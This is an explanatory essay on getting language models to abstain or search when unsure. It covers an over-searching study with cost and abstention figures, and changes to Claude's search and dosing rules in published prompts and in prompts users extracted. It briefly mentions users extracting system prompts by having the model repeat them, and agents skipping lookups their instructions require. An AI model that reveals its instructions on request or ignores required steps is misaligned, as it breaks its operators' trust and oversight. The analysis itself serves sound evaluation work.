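If a model never abstains, a developer can reasonably start by telling it that it may say "I don't know", or by announcing a reward for doing so. Either can make the model abstain on questions it would otherwise have answered. If it then abstains too much, the developer can ask for a confidence figure with each answer, since GPT-5 mini answered more than twice as many questions when the I-CALM prompt included that request. Developers should treat the size of a stated reward or penalty's effect as unknown until they measure the resulting answer rate.

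To test whether a new wording improves the check, a developer needs questions with known answers, including many that the model should answer normally. Without that last group, the premise-checking instruction would have looked like a success, because it increased the rate of objections to false premises from 0% to 74%.

The developer should then run the old and new prompts on the same questions and compare them at equal coverage. If one prompt leads to more answers, the developer can drop its least confident ones until the numbers match. Collecting answers to the declined questions in a separate request, without the instruction, is safer because the wording being tested can't affect them. If the error rates match at equal coverage, the new wording has only moved the threshold for answering. That may be all the developer wants, such as when a wrong answer does far more harm than a missing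 one.

The test has to be repeated for each model, because the same permission can leave one model answering most questions and another almost none.

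## Telling a model to search when it does not know

A model that can search the web doesn't have to decline a question it can't answer from memory. The instruction can become "if you don't know, search", which still depends on the model's judgement of its own knowledge. A false positive here means the model answers from memory when it should have searched, and a false negative means it searches when it didn't need to.

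When a model wrongly judges that it doesn't know something, searching does less harm than saying "I don't know", because the user usually still gets the right answer, only later. A developer can therefore tolerate many more of these false negatives, and can even drop the knowledge check and tell the model to search every time. But searches cost money and take time, and they can lead a model to answer questions it should decline.

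### Searching too much

Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) measured these drawbacks in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*. (They are a different group from the Xie and colleagues who counted phrases of doubt in reasoning.) They collected 1,188 questions, half of them answerable. The others are about something nobody knows, rest on a false premise or leave out a necessary detail. The researchers matched the two halves for meaning and length so that models couldn't tell them apart by style. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" is paired with an answerable question about how many cubs a tiger gives birth to.

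Nine models answered the questions from memory and then again with a search tool, which they could use up to ten times per question. The tool searched a copy of Wikipedia from August 2025. A response counted as correct if it gave the right answer to an answerable question or abstained on an unanswerable one.

The researchers' cost measure, *tokens per correctness* (TPC), divides the total cost of all responses by the number of correct ones:

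$$\text{TPC} = \frac{\sum_q \left(g_q + 0.25\,x_q + 500\,s_q\right)}{\text{number of correct responses}}$$

For each question $q$, $g_q$ is the number of tokens the model writes, $x_q$ is the number it reads, including search results, and $s_q$ is the number of searches. The weights reflect typical prices. A 200-token response that took 2,000 tokens of reading and two searches costs 200 + 500 + 1,000 = 1,700.

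| Average of nine models | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers to answerable questions | 55.5% | 68.8% |
| Abstentions on unanswerable questions | 54.7% | 47.7% |
| TPC | 382 | 765 |

The paper describes these changes as a 24.0% improvement in answers and a 12.8% decline in abstention, but both figures are relative to the starting values. In percentage points, the changes are 13.3 and 7.0.

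The average also makes search look worse for abstention than it was for most of the models. Abstention by Hermes3-3B, one of the two smallest, fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. Across the other eight, abstention fell by an average of only 2.5 points (Kimi-K2's rose slightly), and correct answers rose by almost 13 points. The main drawback of searching for these eight was that most of them spent at least twice as much per correct response.

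Xie and colleagues define over-searching as continuing to search after searching has stopped improving the results. They measure it across many questions, because on a single question a model can be right by luck or switch between right and wrong answers as it reads more. When they raised the limit on o4-mini's search rounds from 0 to 19, correct answers rose sharply with the first round and levelled off at about seven rounds, while abstention kept falling and TPC kept rising.

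They also report that more reasoning makes over-searching worse. When o4-mini's reasoning effort was raised from low to high, its TPC nearly tripled, from 517 to 1,492, while right answers rose by 0.5 points and abstention fell by 1.2. But TPC includes the reasoning tokens themselves, so this increase doesn't show that the model searched more.

Whether a model abstains from answering an unanswerable question seems to depend heavily on what its search returns. Six models abstained 16% to 20% of the time when the results contained only documents that appeared to support an answer, and 89% to 99% of the time when the results contained only signs that the question had no answer. Such signs made up 13% to 22% of the documents the models found. Xie and colleagues suggest that people write mostly about what they know, so a model may take the lack of an answer as a reason to search harder. TPC was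 3.6 times as high when the models searched a noisy collection of web text as when they searched Wikipedia.

The link between documents and abstention is only a correlation, since questions that the web describes as unanswerable may also be easier to recognize as such. When the researchers added such documents to the collection, abstention rose by only 3.6 points, possibly because the added documents ranked too low in the search results to reach the models.

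GPT-4o mini also abstained less after a run of answerable questions in the same conversation. After a run of unanswerable ones, it abstained about as often as before or slightly more.

The researchers also tried three changes to the prompt: telling the models that they could abstain, adding examples of abstaining, and having the models judge whether the question was answerable before responding.

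| Average of six models | Right answers | Abstentions | TPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | 71.4% | 50.2% | 733 |
| Permission to abstain | 69.9% | 60.2% | 555 |
| Examples of abstaining | 69.6% | 63.4% | 584 |
| Judging answerability first | 69.9% | 61.5% | 664 |
| Added documents, original prompt | 70.9% | 53.8% | 736 |

Each of the new prompts raised abstention by at least 10 points and lowered correct answers by less than 2 points. That is a good trade, although almost two fifths of the unanswerable questions still got an answer. Judging answerability first seems to have saved little computation, because the 9% fall in TPC came mostly from more responses being correct.

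Xie and colleagues conclude that none of this fixes the models' inability to search rationally. But their prompts asked about the question rather than the model's own knowledge, so the study doesn't directly test "if you don't know, search."

### Searching too little

The same results give indirect evidence about the opposite error, the false positive. Search raised the share of answerable questions that the models got right by 13 percentage points, so on at least 13% of those questions, the models were wrong from memory and right after searching. Trusting memory on any of these would have been a false positive.

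It is harder to tell how often models that can search fail to do so. Some clearly search sparingly. A search adds at least 500 to a question's cost, and Mistral-Small-24B's total cost averages about 200 per question, so it can't have searched on more than about 40% of them. It still got 32.5% of the answerable questions wrong. But having the tool raised its accuracy by 11 points, about the same gain as for Kimi-K2, whose cost per question was twice as high. Mistral may have mostly skipped searches that wouldn't have helped.

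The test probably understates the danger of relying on memory. Replacing the 2025 copy of Wikipedia with one from 2018 lowered accuracy by only 0.3 points, so only a few of the questions can have depended on recent events. Users also ask about prices, laws and officeholders, which can change after training ends. A model that learned who led a country may still recall the name with high confidence after that person has left office, because nothing inside the model has changed.

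A model's confidence is a poor guide to when it should search, even when the facts have not changed. The frontier models in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* stated high confidence in most of their wrong answers, so an instruction to search only when confidence is low would have left those answers unchecked. Familiar names would cause the same problem, because a model that mistakes recognizing a name for knowing the answer would not be prompted to search.

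Models also skip lookups that their instructions require, as the agents in AgentOrca did. A model instructed to search doesn't need to judge its own knowledge, but it still has to follow the instruction.

### How Anthropic's search instructions changed

Anthropic's instructions to Claude have moved away from relying on the model's own judgement. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described the version from May 2025. Anthropic had published the main part of the prompt but not the tool instructions, so Willison took those from a leaked copy. The search instructions alone were 6,471 tokens long.

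The prompt instructed Claude to search only when the information was more recent than its training, the topic was changing rapidly or the question needed real-time data. These conditions concern the subject of the question, so strictly they aren't conditions about what Claude knows. The prompt also gave the end of January 2025 as the date after which Claude should not rely on its knowledge, although Anthropic's documentation put the end of the training data at March 2025. Willison guesses that the earlier date kept Claude from answering confidently about months it had only partly learned about.

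They came with a knowledge condition. Claude was to answer questions about stable information from its own knowledge first, and not search if that knowledge was enough. If it was unclear whether a search was needed, Claude was to answer directly and offer to search, so a user who wanted the answer checked had to ask again.

By April 2026, prompts that users extracted from Claude contained nearly the opposite rule. *Claude Opus 4.7*, a user-made comparison of two extracted prompts, marks a section named "search_first" as new on April 17. *Claude Opus 4.7 System Prompt* (2026), an extraction dated five days later, has the same wording. The section requires Claude to search before answering any factual question about the present-day world and adds that Claude's confidence is "not an excuse to skip search". Its examples are the price of a product and the leader of a country, which "may feel known"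 but can change.

The section also tells the model not to answer from memory and then offer to check, which the 2025 instructions had recommended for doubtful cases. A later version bans ending a response by offering to look up something the user has already asked for. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, another user-made comparison, shows the section in only one of its two prompts. That prompt is apparently Opus 4.8's, because *Claude Fable 5's system prompt leaked* quotes a Fable 5 prompt that seems to begin with product information instead. Anthropic may have dropped the rule for Fable 5 or moved it to another part of the prompt.

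Users extracted all of this search_first text by getting the model to repeat its instructions. A model can misquote its instructions, but separate extractions agree, so the section is unlikely to have been invented.

Anthropic's own page for the model, *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 4.7* (2026), does not include the section in the version dated November 9, 2026. In the published prompt, Anthropic tells Claude to answer questions about current officeholders with the latest information it has, note that it may be outdated and point the user to web search.

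That doesn't show the extracted text is false. Anthropic's *System prompts* explains that the company publishes one version of the prompt for each current model, used in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions for chats with search turned on, where an instruction to search would belong. In *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 similarly described its web search guidelines as a separate block outside the published prompt. The published pages therefore can't show whether Anthropic still uses search_first.

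The published prompts of newer models don't contain it either. It is missing from Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), also dated November 9, and *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), dated September 1. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Opus 4.8* (2026) begins with product information, while the extracted prompt for the same model begins with search_first.

Anthropic has not explained the change, but one possible reason is that Claude was answering from memory when it should have searched. Willison remarked in 2025 that one can often read a system prompt as a list of things the model did before its developer told it not to. If that applies here, the line about confidence is indirect evidence that Claude searched too rarely.

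The extracted Opus 4.7 prompt does give a reason for a related rule about searching a user's past conversations: "An unnecessary search is cheap; a missed one costs the person real effort." Anthropic may have reasoned the same way about web search, which the passage doesn't mention.

### Three rules in one published prompt

The published Opus 4.7 prompt of November 9 contains three rules for when Claude may lack something it needs. Only one of them depends solely on whether Claude knows something.

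| Subject | Rule | Type | What Claude no longer judges | What Claude still judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled facts | If not certain that a fact is true and relevant, say so and suggest turning on web search | Knowledge condition | Nothing | Whether it is certain |
| Missing capabilities | Call a tool named tool_search before concluding that a capability or piece of context is unavailable | Mandatory check | Whether it has a suitable tool | Whether the request needs one, and whether a result fits |
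| Children's medicines | If search is unavailable or doesn't find the label, give no dose from memory | Observable condition | Whether it remembers the dose correctly | Whether the rule applies, and whether it has found the right label |

This rule for recalled facts tells Claude what to do when it is uncertain, but doesn't help it judge when it should be. If Claude confidently misremembers something, it gives no warning. The rule adds at most a sentence to the response and can apply to any subject. With search turned off, Claude has only its own judgement to rely on for most of the facts it recalls.

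**Missing capabilities.** Claude initially sees only some of its tools. Others, such as those for the user's location or calendar, load only after it calls tool_search. A model that judged its abilities by the visible tools could therefore be wrongly certain that it lacked one.

Anthropic added the rule to the published prompt with Opus 4.7, as Willison (2026) noted at the time in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*. Under the original wording from April 16, given in Anthropic's *System Prompts* (2026), a statement that Claude lacks access to something is "only correct" after tool_search has found no matching tool. The November version tells Claude to treat tool_search as free.

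The rule makes Claude check whether information is missing before acting on the belief that it is. It does little when Claude wrongly assumes it has the information. For example, if Claude assumes it already knows which city the user lives in, it won't think anything is missing, so it won't check.

The rule for children's medicines sold without a prescription first appears in the October 30 entry and was not in the Opus 4.7 prompt of April 16. If the user gives neither the child's age nor weight, Claude asks for both. If it can search, it finds the product's label and checks it against an official copy, for example on DailyMed, a US database of drug labels. It then reports the dose the label gives for that child. If it can't search or doesn't find the label, it gives no number and refers the user to the label's dosing chart, a pharmacist or the child's doctor.

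Claude must not give a dose without the label, however confident it is and even if it remembers the correct dose. Anyone with a record of the conversation can check whether Claude found a label and whether it gave a number anyway, so breaches are much easier to detect than breaches of "if you are not certain".

In chats with search turned off, where Anthropic uses the published version, the rule should always lead to a referral unless the user supplies the label. Some parents will get no number from a model that would have given the right one. These false negatives are the more serious kind because the user ends up without an answer.

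According to the prompt, Claude should rely on the label because small errors can seriously harm infants and toddlers and the label is the most reliable source. The prompt doesn't explain why Anthropic used a different type of rule for each subject. It is plausible that the company removed Claude's judgement where errors do the most harm or where checking is easy. Claude can check a dose against an authoritative label and a tool against a searchable list, but no single source covers everything it might recall.

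### Knowledge conditions in newer prompts

The newer published prompts still include knowledge conditions. The Opus 5 prompt has the same rules on recalled facts and children's medicines, but not the rule on tool_search. The September prompt for Fable 5.1 has only the rule on recalled facts, in a stronger form. If Claude states a web address, figure, name or other specific fact that it can't verify, it must say that it can't. If it has no real basis for such a fact, it must say that it doesn't know instead of guessing.

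The first of these additions could leave Claude with less to judge, because being unable to verify a figure is different from being uncertain about it. With search turned off, Claude can't verify any figure it knows only from memory, so if it followed the rule literally, it would attach a warning to every such figure. Users would soon learn to ignore the warnings. Claude probably has to read the rule more loosely, which means it must again judge how sure it is. The second addition, about having no real basis, depends on what Claude knows under any reading.

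The Fable 5.1 prompt also replaces a knowledge condition in its rule on names. Claude must not use a name that the person hasn't given, even if an email address suggests it. Claude can see in the conversation whether the person has given a name, so it doesn't need to judge how likely its guess is to be right.

### The judgement that remains

Under search_first, Claude has to judge whether a question is about the present-day world, but not whether it knows the answer. A question about who leads a country clearly is. This is less obvious for a question about how many known moons Saturn has, because the number sounds fixed even though astronomers keep revising it. A model that mistakes a changing fact for a permanent one won't search, and the user may get an outdated answer.

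This judgement is still easier than deciding whether a particular memory is correct, because it depends on the question and on general knowledge of which things change. A developer can write down examples of both kinds of question, as the extracted prompt does, and two readers will usually agree about a new case. A model can also classify a question correctly even when its memory of the answer is wrong.

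The dosing rule also leaves Claude decisions like this. It applies only when the user explicitly says the medicine is for a child, and not when a healthcare professional asks for work. If a user asks about the dose for someone who weighs 10 kilograms, the patient is almost certainly a child, but the user hasn't said so. Claude also has to recognize the right label, since similar products can differ in strength. The instruction to confirm the label against an official copy helps with that, but it requires another lookup.

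A mandatory search doesn't guarantee a right answer either. With search, the models that Xie and colleagues tested still got 31% of the answerable questions wrong. Some questions about the present have no known answer, and a model told to search anyway could retrieve misleading documents. When six models searched the real web instead of Wikipedia, they gave slightly more right answers (72.3% compared with 71.4%) but abstained less on unanswerable questions (46.5% compared with 50.2%).

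### What extra searches cost

The invented model from the first section shows the size of the trade-off. It would get 400 of 1,000 questions wrong from memory. Its knowledge check flags 160 of those 400, along with 30 questions it would get right. Suppose also that 300 of the 1,000 questions are about present-day facts, and that the model would get 200 of those 300 wrong.

| Instruction | Searches | Needless searches | Wrong answers left unchecked |
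|---|---|---|---|
| Search if you don't know | 190 | 30 | 240 |
| Search for every present-day fact | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| Search for every question | 1,000 | 600 | 0 |

Searching for every question checks every wrong answer, but 60% of the searches are needless, and the rest don't always correct the error. In the over-searching study, search reduced wrong answers to answerable questions by about 30%. At that rate, searching every time would correct 120 errors, compared with 48 when the model searches only if it judges that it doesn't know. The 810 additional searches would correct 72 more answers, or about one for every 11 searches.

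The rule for present-day facts does better if the model's errors are concentrated on those facts and if searching corrects more of them than it does on other questions. Both seem likely for prices and officeholders, but the over-searching study has too few questions about recent events to confirm this. The rule wouldn't help with a wrong date in medieval history, which the model would still have to recognize as doubtful.

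TPC also leaves out the time the user waits for each search. Telling the model to treat tool_search as free affects how readily it calls the tool, but each call still takes just as long. In the Opus 4.7 prompt's example, "did my team win last night", Claude may need one search to find out which team the user follows and another to find a way to get the score. Most users would probably accept that delay over being told that the information is unavailable. They may be less patient when Claude looks up a president who took office years ago, but search_first makes no exception for that.
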